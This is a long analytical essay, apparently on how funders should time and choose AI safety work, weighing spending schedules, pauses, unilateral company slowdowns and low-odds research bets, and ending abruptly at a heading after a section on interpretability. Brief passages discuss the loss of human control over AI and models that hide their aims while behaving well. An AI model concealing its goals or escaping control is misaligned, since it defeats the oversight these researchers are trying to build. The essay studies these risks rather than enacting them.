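In his 2014 essay on when to work on existential risk, Ord says the main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell which work would help against it. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

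Other kinds of work gain from an early start. "Course setting", Ord's term for finding out whether a field is heading in the right direction, matters more when most of the effort is still to come. Self-improvement gives people lasting skills or influence, which they can use for longer if they gain them early. Growth means using today's labour to produce more labour later. Invested money might double in two or three decades, while an hour spent recruiting people to a cause might eventually produce a hundred hours of work. Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

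Money, influence and supporters also stay useful if the funder turns out to be wrong about which danger matters most. Ord therefore advised people to build up these resources over the following decade and leave most direct research for the decades after that. He made an exception for early research that earns the subject academic respect or shows whether a risk is real. A foundational programme could count as course setting if it showed that the field's main approach cannot work.

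That decade ended in 2024. If recent forecasts are right, much less time remains than Ord expected for the direct research he wanted to postpone.

The box model gives a rough test of whether to wait another year. Investing the $50 million for a year at 8.5% would raise the grant's chance of success from 5.0% to 5.3%, an improvement of about 6%. Waiting is better only if the chance that the deadline falls during that year is below 6%. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 5 chance within five years averages a little over 4% a year, which makes waiting slightly better. An even chance within two years would mean a risk of about 29% a year, and the money would have to do about 40% more good after the wait to justify the delay. Investment returns can't provide that, but better knowledge might, for instance if a test due next spring will show which of two approaches works.

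### A model of how fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) turns considerations like these into a spending schedule. The deadline in its model is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A single funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. The funder's aim is to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

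Spending builds up two stocks, research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models, and influence is how much control the funder's side has over how companies develop AGI. Cook and Corlouer guess that research loses about 3% of its value a year, and that influence loses half its value in under three years because companies that listen to the funder may fall behind others that don't. Rapid spending is also inefficient, since doubling a year's research budget adds only 23% to the research it produces, and doubling the budget for influence adds 15% to the influence gained.

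Together, the stocks determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. If *p(t)* is the probability density that AGI arrives at time *t*, and *Q(t)* is the chance of success if it does, the funder chooses the schedule that maximises

∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt.

The discount rate *d*, which Cook and Corlouer set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The table shows the average share of capital that the best schedule spends each year from 2022 to 2030.

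| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

(Different passages of the essay give slightly different figures for the two lowest entries, all between 5% and 9%.)

Because of the S-shaped curve, the hard problem warrants the slowest spending if AGI is decades away and the fastest if it is eight years away. With decades, a funder at the flat bottom of the curve can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but eight years leaves no time to save.

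Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending 3% at most. The schedule matters most when AGI is near. If the median forecast for its arrival is 2030 and the problem is of medium difficulty, the best schedule does 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year, but if the median is 2050 and the problem is hard, it does less than 2% better.

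They also considered a "fire alarm", an event from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. A funder who can then spend a tenth of the money in the last six months does 36% better than one who gets no alarm. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, the gain is 56%. In their results, the best rate of spending before the alarm also goes up, though one might expect a funder counting on an alarm to save more for it. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic is probably the nearest thing to an alarm so far, but forecasters who have read it still disagree by more than a decade about when AGI will arrive.

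The essay's model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose the central values himself, after "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". He and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its crude treatment of other people's research. If academics or companies will solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. They also assume that spending cannot change when AGI arrives, which excludes delay from the start. Foundational research poses a further difficulty, because preparedness in the model grows a little with every dollar, whereas a foundational problem may yield almost nothing until somebody solves it.

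### Funding and forecasts since 2022

Cook and Corlouer's model, published on 24 October 2022, used an estimate that people in the effective altruism community had about $32 billion, including the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That estimate was out of date within three weeks, when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The model assumed the money would grow at 20% a year at first, with no chance of losing more than half of it. A funder who saves for a later opportunity has to allow for that kind of loss as well as for the deadline.

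Spending has since grown. Cook and Corlouer counted $243.5 million that Open Philanthropy granted between 2015 and 2022 to reduce AI risk. In 2026 the same funder, renamed Coefficient Giving, committed $160 million to Resolution, about two-thirds of that total.

The forecasts have changed even more. Metaculus's median forecast for general AI was 2040 in October 2022 and November 2030 in July 2026, so the expected wait fell from about 18 years to a little over four. The first column of the table is now the closest match, but it assumes an eight-year wait, so the best rates today are probably higher than 25% to 35%.

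A funder may not be able to spend that fast and still spend well. Cook and Corlouer noted that grantmakers already had too few staff to assess proposals and too few projects that could absorb large sums. A funder may reasonably hold money back because good projects are scarce, or to pay for AI labour once it becomes useful. Holding it back to earn interest makes sense only if the funder still expects the deadline to be far off.

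### Why time and research need each other

The other way to gain time is to delay the deadline. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says safe development depends on three abilities: "safety progress", developing new levels of AI capability safely; "risk evaluation", tracking and forecasting how dangerous a given step would be; and "capability restraint", steering or holding back development when safety requires it. Foundational research contributes mainly to safety progress, and a pause is a form of capability restraint.

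Restraint can be very valuable when little time is left. In the earlier two-step example, where insights arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, doubling that rate raises the chance of a usable method within two years from 13% to 22%. Doubling the time to four years instead raises it to 34%, because that has the same effect as doubling the rates of both steps.

But the value of the time depends on how much research goes on during it:

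| Insights per year | Chance with two years left | Chance with four years left | Gain from two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| 0.2 | 13% | 34% | 21 points |
| 0.4 | 22% | 53% | 31 points |

If nobody worked on the problem, a delay of any length would add nothing. In the table, doubling the rate of insight from 0.2 to 0.4 adds about 10 points with two years left and 19 with four. When time is short, a funder who expects either a delay or a lot of research has more reason to pay for the other.

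Delay also gives everyone working on the problem more time. A researcher with five years left can contribute five years of work. If 1,000 people are working on the problem, someone who postpones the deadline by two days adds more than five researcher-years in total. But very few people can expect to move the date by two days, and some who try may make a later delay harder to achieve.

A pause may also delay the deadline by less than its own length. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, development could go faster once it ends. Suppose a two-year pause shortens the remaining development from two years to one. Researchers then have three years instead of four, and their chance of finding a usable method is 23%. The pause raises that chance by 11 percentage points instead of 21.

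### How long a delay is worth

Delay also does harm, and for people alive today the harm could be large. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

His first calculation sets aside timing. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life whenever

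(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This doesn't mean that anyone should launch at a 97% risk if the risk will soon be lower. Waiting another year makes sense if the safety work done in that year reduces the risk by enough to outweigh the ordinary deaths that occur in the meantime. The table uses Bostrom's two life expectancies and an invented starting risk of 50% that falls by a constant percentage each year.

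| Fall in risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Bostrom found that both very slow and very fast safety progress favour a short delay. If research makes almost no difference, people die while they wait and gain little safety. If it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate. He notes, however, that if the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, it is best never to launch.

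These results assume a person-affecting view, in which only the interests of people who already exist count. Bostrom adopts it for this analysis and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. People may therefore disagree about how long to wait because they disagree about whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a long future would see a year's delay as harmful only if something else might destroy that future in the meantime. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10% a year, the best delay rises from about nine years to about 38 under this view.

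Bostrom also asks when a pause would do the most good. Before powerful systems exist, safety researchers can work only with theory and weaker models. Once a powerful system exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then a return to the earlier pace. In many of his scenarios, it is best to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full release.

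This suggests that a foundational programme should prepare for a period when researchers can test ideas they can now only argue about. If they already had a theory of what to measure, they could save much of the time in a short pause. But if nobody will agree to a pause, hurrying to the point where one would be useful only brings the deadline forward.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause again. Development could move to secret or military projects. A temporary halt could also become a permanent ban. Katja Grace, who has long studied the future of AI, thinks this last danger is small. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she argues that people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology for an extremely long time, and that stopping dangerous AI too little would be far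 worse than stopping AI too much. On Bostrom's premise, a permanent ban would deprive existing people of most of what they stand to gain, so the two disagree partly about values and partly about how governments behave.

### Turning a delay into safety

A company can stop improving its AI without making it any safer. The AI Futures Project has suggested four ways to slow a leading company: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, a rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old, and a limit on catastrophic risk, such as 1% a month. In its version of the pause, all of the company's computing power goes to customers, leaving none for safety research.

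Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what happens when more computing power goes to safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company takes 18 months to go from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, it spends 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control. Each month that a powerful AI is in use adds to the risk, and so does each advance in capability, however slowly the company makes it.

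Suppose a regulator lets customers lose about 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months, and the company uses the freed computing power for safety research, mostly early on. A risk of catastrophe that would be 75% at full speed falls to 51%, and one that would be 25% falls to 14%. In both cases the cumulative hazard, meaning the risk rate added up over the period, roughly halves. Early safety research is worth more because its results protect against everything that follows. Slowing capability research as well would lower the risk by less than another percentage point.

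That last result depends on how a company divides its computing power. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. A company that puts so much into capability research can give some of it up with little delay, and doing so becomes the cheaper way to fund more safety research.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a longer delay, in which a company first puts all of its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along its original path, some months late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%, and customers lose 13% of the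 value of five years of service.

The 8% figure depends on safety research being productive enough, which nobody has measured. With a risk limit of about 1% a month and a maximum delay of one year, Gan finds that safety research must be at least 57% as productive as in the central scenario. Below that level, no division of the computing power can meet both the limit and the deadline. Gan therefore concludes, as in the two-step example, that extra time helps only if research done in that time produces protection.

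Neither paper estimates the actual chance of a catastrophe. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and a rival company appears only as a limit on how long the delay may last. Both papers also model safety knowledge as growing steadily with effort, which suits testing and monitoring better than a foundational problem that may need one decisive idea. The figures are best read as showing how much could depend on how a delay is used.

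### Should a careful company stop on its own?

During 2026, slowing AI development became a mainstream proposal inside AI companies. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In the text, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they ask for "the option to buy time" and say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios described the same difficulty in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States and China pause together temporarily.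 Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group was not opposed to growth but that people had to avoid the risks to benefit from it.

The sharpest disagreement is about what to do if no such agreement comes. Scott Alexander's essay "Against SURA" addresses this question. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that a company worried about AI should stop whether or not its competitors do, its employees should resign, and a worried country should restrict AI even if other countries race ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes this definition and summarises Alexander's argument before replying to it.

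Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He thinks much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment most seriously stay ahead of the rest. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they use their lead to pause and work on safety, and release their systems only when a less careful company is about to catch up. If the careful companies or their safety staff leave now, nobody will be able to do this.

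The economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026) agrees, arguing in *Three Points About AI Safety* that a company can take costly precautions only if it has a lead, and that if the leaders paused, others could catch up and take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he writes that his views are independent of the company.

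Mowshowitz grants that Plan C accounts for a large part of the chance of success, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that calls to stop do Plan C much harm, though an extreme campaign might. He expects a reasonable campaign to help the global pause and, if anything, to help Plan C slightly too, because resignations and public warnings raise awareness. He also thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

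Geoffrey Irving of Resolution objects that Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he describes a company that stops training more capable models on terms it sets, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the others do not follow. Such a company gives up part of its lead but does not stop competing permanently. Irving doesn't claim that this would be easy. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors were responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

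An example with invented figures shows where these positions differ. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 60% after a coordinated pause, 30% if companies race with a careful one in the lead, and 20% if they race after the careful one has left. If the careful company stays, everyone agrees to pause with a probability of 10%, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 33%. Leaving for good improves on this only if it raises the chance of a coordinated pause from 10% to at least 33%. If the company can return after a failed pause with enough of its lead left for a 28% chance of a good outcome, leaving only has to raise the chance of a pause to 16%.

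Someone who thinks racing is almost hopeless will see the choice differently. If the chance of a good outcome from a race is 5% whoever leads, the company loses nothing by leaving, and any increase in the chance of a coordinated pause justifies leaving. Much of the dispute over stopping is therefore about how hard alignment is. The rest is about how other companies would react, which is untested because no major AI company has yet left the race.

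Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a moral objection that these figures leave out. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he argues that Plan C amounts to the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race, because in both, a group that believes itself to be good builds something dangerous before others can. He appeals to a principle he learned from Alexander's own earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company considered itself the careful one and followed Plan C, they would all speed up and none would gain a lead.

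Alexander replied that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. His second is for the most safety-minded companies to agree on one among themselves, though he accepted that they might fail to. Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and still finds the position morally distasteful, though he writes that the strongest argument should win, not the loudest. The principle doesn't settle the matter, because Alexander wants everyone to stop and disagrees with his critics about what to do when others refuse. It does give a careful company a reason to announce in advance the conditions under which it would stop, so that others can check whether it means to use its lead as Plan C requires.

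### Where the next dollar should go

A funder that doesn't control an AI company faces a narrower choice, which Seth Herd and a writer known as cousin_it debated in November. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026), they say they exchanged statements privately and revised them until neither wanted further changes. Each convinced the other on many points.

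Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI model and so only a rough guide, outlines where the two sides ended up. One side holds that campaigning for a slowdown gets too little money, because AI companies move faster than society does. Ralph Nader's campaigns helped to make cars safer, though he never worked on car technology. The other side answers that such general arguments can't be used to rank particular projects, and offers a spreadsheet for readers to enter their own estimates. Its first priority would be to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems.

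According to the summary, the options can also interfere with each other. Some alignment work may do harm by hiding signs of misalignment that would have alarmed people into slowing down. If all the worried employees resign, only the optimists will be left. The exchange suggests that under 5% of the companies' alignment staff should resign publicly, and a larger share of the staff who make AI more capable. The figure is a guess, but it allows for options between everybody leaving and nobody leaving.

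A funder can compare the two options using the two-step example. Suppose a research grant raises the rate of insight from 0.2 to 0.21 a year. With two years left, it adds about 0.55 percentage points to the chance of a usable method. A campaign that costs the same and wins a two-year delay adds 21 points. If a failed campaign does no harm, the campaign is the better choice when it has more than about a 2.6% chance of causing the delay. If faster development afterwards would shrink the delay to one year, the campaign needs a chance of more than about 5%.

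Nobody knows whether a given campaign has a 5% chance of delaying AI by two years or a 0.05% chance. Advocates of slowing AI complain that people treat such doubts as decisive only when the proposal is a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that technical researchers meet enormous obstacles with enthusiasm, while many people dismiss slowing AI as too difficult before thinking about it much. The comparison is fair, since any estimate of a 5% chance of solving a foundational problem is also largely guesswork. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once worked mainly on foundational problems, has moved most of its effort to policy.

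A successful campaign would also make the research grant more valuable, since the same grant adds 1.2 points with four years left, compared with 0.55 with two. A funder who learns that governments are about to agree on a long pause should move money into research that needs the extra time before the pause begins, because new teams take months to hire.

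## Whether low odds count against funding in themselves

A research grant with a 5% chance of producing an insight and a campaign with a 3% chance of delaying AI will both probably fail. The calculations so far have compared such options by their average results. Many people would still hesitate to spend $50 million on something that will almost certainly achieve nothing, even if it has the best average result.

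To test that hesitation, suppose a research programme has a 1% chance of full success, meaning that researchers find the insight, turn it into a method and persuade people to use it, all before the deadline. Success is worth $10 billion and failure is worth nothing. The same money spent elsewhere would certainly do $80 million worth of good.

### The case for backing likely failures

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. The research has a 1% chance of producing $10 billion, so its expected value is $100 million, and a funder who goes by expected value prefers it to the sure $80 million. The $100 million already accounts for the 99% chance of failure, so on this view it would be a mistake to count that chance again as a separate reason against funding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational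 Choice* (2022) describes a more general version of this rule as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to an end, but lists risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to charitable funding in *Hits-based giving* (2016). He wrote that he was open to supporting work with a more than 90% chance of failure, because a few enormous successes could make up for many failed projects. Philanthropists don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public, so they can back ideas that companies and governments won't. His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for much of the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who funded crucial early work on the contraceptive pill.

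Karnofsky chose these examples because they had succeeded, so they show how much a success can be worth but not how often one occurs. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study of the success rate. When the margin is narrow, a small difference in that rate can change the decision. If the true chance in the example is 0.7% instead of 1%, the research is worth $70 million and the funder should choose the alternative.

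### Caution about how the world turns out

A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount of something to a gamble with the same average. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) points out that a philanthropist can be averse to risk in how well the world goes or in how much good they personally do. The two attitudes can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, and the world is worth 100 without one and 0 with one. The research has a 1% chance of being what prevents the catastrophe, so it lowers the risk to 19%. The alternative leaves the risk at 20% but raises the value of a world without a catastrophe from 100 to 101.25. Both options raise the world's expected value from 80 to 81.

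One simple way to represent risk aversion is to take the square root of each outcome's value before averaging, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The research then scores 8.10 and the alternative 8.05. To match the research, the alternative would have to improve the surviving world by about 2.5, twice as much as before. The research is like fire insurance, in that most buyers never make a claim, but it pays out in the case they fear most.

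Greaves and colleagues note that this kind of caution can also count against preventing catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction, and that if humanity survives there is a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of one so full of suffering that it is worth −100. Preventing extinction then has an expected value of 80, but only 40 for someone who gives suffering five times as much weight. A cautious funder therefore has to decide which outcome they most want to avoid.

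### The wish to make a difference

Someone who is averse to risk in their own contribution would rate the same grant much lower. If they score each outcome as the square root of the good they do in millions of dollars, the research has an expected score of 1 and the sure alternative scores about 8.9. They would fund the research only if success were worth at least $800 billion, 80 times the original figure.

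This attitude can lead a group of people who want to help to do less good, though many of them would find it natural. Suppose 100 funders can each back a different approach to a problem, and exactly one approach will work. Each funder has a 1% chance of backing the right one. If they all fund research, they are certain to produce $10 billion of good in total, compared with $8 billion if each chooses the sure $80 million. Greaves and colleagues give an example with two people, in which the result is certain to be worse if both choose the safe option than if both take the risk.

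The attitude can also mislead a person acting alone. In another of their examples, a coin toss partly determines how well the world goes, and the person has to choose before the toss. The table gives the value of the world, with a bonus of 1 added to option B.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose that option A leads to a world worth either 10 or 20, and option B to a world worth either 10 or 21, with equal probability in each case. B is therefore better for the world. But A always adds 10 to what would have happened anyway, while B adds either nothing or 21. Someone who dislikes the risk of making no difference may choose A.

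Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences don't express pure benevolence, though they don't call them immoral. A person may want their life to have meaning, but if they want that meaning to come from helping others, it is odd to choose an option that helps others less. The authors admit that their argument about groups isn't conclusive. They don't object to maximising the expected difference one makes, and someone who did that would fund the research.

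### Treating a small chance as zero

A more radical proposal is to ignore very unlikely outcomes altogether. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. One of Monton's arguments is that people live only once, so a policy that would benefit them over millions of lives may well leave them worse off in the one they have.

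The proposal needs a threshold below which a chance counts as zero. The naturalist Buffon set his at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. According to Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of getting heads 50 times in a row. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, has no doubt that the threshold should be below 1 in 100. A 1% chance is therefore too large to ignore on any of these views. *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* also notes that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million events.

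The threshold could still matter to small donors. Someone who contributes $1,000 to the $50 million programme buys about a 1 in 5 million chance of success, which Buffon would ignore. If all 50,000 such donors reasoned this way, nobody would fund a programme whose overall chance is 100 times his threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends judging repeated or joint actions together. For example, a seatbelt makes almost no difference on a one-mile drive, but the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. One reader replied that a driver's decision today influences that driver's later decisions, while a donor has far less influence over other people's donations.

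Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* goes further and defends acting on any chance, however small, if the prize is big enough. It starts with the certainty of saving one life. Most people would give that up for a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion. They would probably accept another tiny reduction in the odds for another vast increase in the number of lives. After about 4.6 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is down to 1%, and after about 35 million it is near Monton's threshold. Anyone who refuses to continue must hold that, at some point, no prize is large enough to justify reducing the odds by one part in a million.

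Wilkinson accepts that some people will find this easier to believe than his conclusion, so he adds other arguments. Giving each additional life less weight as the total grows, up to some limit, would avoid the conclusion, but the right choice today could then depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, which no grant can change. The same objection applies to taking the square root of the world's value, as in the catastrophe example.

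A funder considering a 1% chance doesn't have to accept Wilkinson's conclusion about astronomically small chances. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes Christian Tarsney's middle position, that acting on tiny chances is neither required nor forbidden. Wilkinson also warns, more practically, that people already dismiss chances they shouldn't. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

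### Forty programmes and one deadline

Wilkinson replies to Monton that many people's decisions determine how well the world goes, so their successes and failures can average out even though each person lives only once. Zhao argues similarly in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that over a long series of choices, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to always choose the option with the highest expected value.

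Suppose funders support 40 independent programmes, each with a 5% chance of an insight, as in the running example. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%.

The 40 programmes would cost $2 billion at $50 million each, and on average two would succeed. If each had a 1% chance of success instead, the chance of at least one success would be only 33%.

These figures assume that one programme's failure doesn't make another's more likely. But AI safety programmes share a deadline. Suppose there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before any of them can finish, and that each has a 10% chance of success if it arrives later. Each programme still has a 5% chance overall, and the average number of successes is still two. But the chance of at least one success falls to

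0.5 × (1 − 0.9^40) ≈ 49%.

Adding more programmes of the same kind could never raise this probability above 50%. A 41st would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, while a single programme with a 10% chance of success in the early case would add about 5 points.

Programmes that work on the same problem also face the same difficulty. In the box model, 40 grants of $50 million would raise total effort on one problem from $50 million to $2.05 billion. If nobody else contributes, their combined chance of success is about 27%, because a problem too hard for the first few grants is quite likely to be too hard for the rest.

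Pooling can also make individual grants less valuable. If one success is enough and the programmes are independent, the last of the 40 adds only about 0.7 percentage points, because at least one of the others will probably succeed. A funder who goes by expected value should count those 0.7 points instead of the programme's own 5% chance of success. Someone who wants to make a difference might feel reassured by an 87% chance of belonging to a successful group, but Greaves and colleagues ask why that person should care about that group's success instead of everyone's.

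### When nobody can estimate the odds

Rethink Priorities uses roulette to distinguish small but known chances from beliefs about how the world works. A player knows the odds of each bet at a well-run casino, but at an unfamiliar one has to guess how likely it is that the wheel is rigged. The 1% figure for the research is a belief about the world, since it combines guesses about the problem's difficulty, the time for conversion and the behaviour of decision-makers.

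Monton also argues that people can't assign precise probabilities to the huge number of remote possibilities, and that they should avoid life-changing decisions that a tiny adjustment to their estimates would reverse. Rethink Priorities builds on this to argue for rounding a small chance down to zero only when the evidence is too coarse to distinguish the two. The threshold then depends on the quality of the evidence, so a 1% chance backed by a long record might count when a 1% guess would not.

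Suppose the funder can say only that the chance of success is somewhere between zero and 2%. The research is worth more than the sure $80 million if the chance is above 0.8%, which is inside that range. The choice therefore depends on how the funder deals with the doubt:

| Method | Value of the research | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Use the midpoint, 1% | $100 million | research |
| Average the midpoint with a 0.2% success rate for similar projects | $60 million | alternative |
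| Give the lowest figure three-quarters of the weight and the highest a quarter | $50 million | alternative |
| Round down to zero | nothing | alternative |
| Use the highest figure, 2% | $200 million | research |

Someone who goes by expected value would use the first method, or the second if there is a relevant record of similar projects. The third is a form of ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known odds. Greaves and colleagues argue that this aversion counts against the research only if the funder applies it to their own contribution. The probability of an AI catastrophe is already unknown, and there is no particular reason to think that research meant to prevent one would make it more uncertain.

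Rounding a low chance down to zero is hardest to defend when a mistake in one direction would be far worse than a mistake in the other. Rethink Priorities considers a missile that might deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, with a chance of success between zero and about 1 in 900 million. Building a missile that doesn't work wastes money, but wrongly assuming it won't work could lead to everyone's death, so the builders have a good reason to use a higher figure. That reason is weaker if the missile might also make things worse, for instance if terrorists could steal it and steer an asteroid towards Earth. Safety research might similarly do harm by speeding up AI development or giving people false confidence. A funder who uses the highest plausible chance of success should also consider the highest plausible chance of harm.

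The funder could also pay for a pilot study. If the chance of success is equally likely to be 2% or zero, a pilot that showed which it was would be worth up to $40 million, because the funder could switch to the alternative if it was zero. But if the pilot took a year, and there was a 29% chance that this delay would make the programme miss the deadline, the pilot would be worth only about $11 million.

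## Foundational and near-term AI safety work compared

A funder who is willing to back an unlikely success still has to compare it with a likely one. Suppose that a foundational programme and a near-term one cost the same and have these chances, which are invented for illustration:

| Programme | Insight | Method ready in time | Uptake | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 5% | 80% | 30% | 1.2% |
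| Near-term | 60% | 90% | 80% | 43% |

The near-term programme is 36 times as likely to succeed, so the foundational one is the better choice only if its success would be worth more than 36 times as much.

### When a ratio of 36 is plausible

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 50%, and success in the near-term programme would lower it by one percentage point. Success in the foundational programme would then have to lower it by 36 points, which is roughly what one might hope for from a complete solution to alignment. If near-term success would lower the risk by two points, foundational success would have to lower it by 72, which is more than the whole risk. A funder who expects near-term success to lower the risk by that much therefore can't justify this foundational programme, however optimistic they are about theory.

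The ratio is much easier to reach if near-term methods will stop working on far more capable systems. A better filter for this year's models might then lower the risk of catastrophe by only a hundredth of a point, so the foundational programme would need to lower it by about a third of a point. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two kinds of work is about how far present methods will carry over to those systems.

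The size of the stakes can't justify the ratio, though people often cite it. Extinction would be equally bad whichever programme prevented it, so the stakes multiply the value of both programmes by the same factor. The people the foundational programme trains don't justify the ratio either, unless the near-term programme would train fewer or less useful ones.

Small changes to the example can move the ratio a long way:

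| Change to the example | Payoff ratio needed |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Only a 39% chance of turning a theoretical insight into a method in time | 74 |
| AI labour raises the chance of an insight from 5% to 21.7% | 8.3 |
| Companies would have developed the near-term method anyway in nine cases out of ten | 3.6 |
| The foundational programme costs a tenth as much | 3.6 |

The 39% comes from the earlier two-step example with a deadline two years away, and the 21.7% from the case in which AI systems take up a question only because people did the groundwork. The last two rows usually get too little attention. A few mathematicians need far less money than a team that trains large models, and a funder may learn more by asking a company what it already plans to build than by asking another expert about the odds of a breakthrough.

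### Reading a neural network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Its most ambitious form, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the actual computation. Elhage and colleagues (2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read (quoted in testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). They hoped it might even reveal safety problems in powerful models that nobody had built yet.

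Foundational research on reading a model's computation would have a very large payoff if it worked. Developers can't rule out that a model is hiding its aims just by watching it behave well, but they might be able to if they could read its computation.

The obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated concepts. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts wherever they won't interfere. Researchers therefore built sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They hoped each entry would stand for one concept.

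### Google DeepMind's change of method

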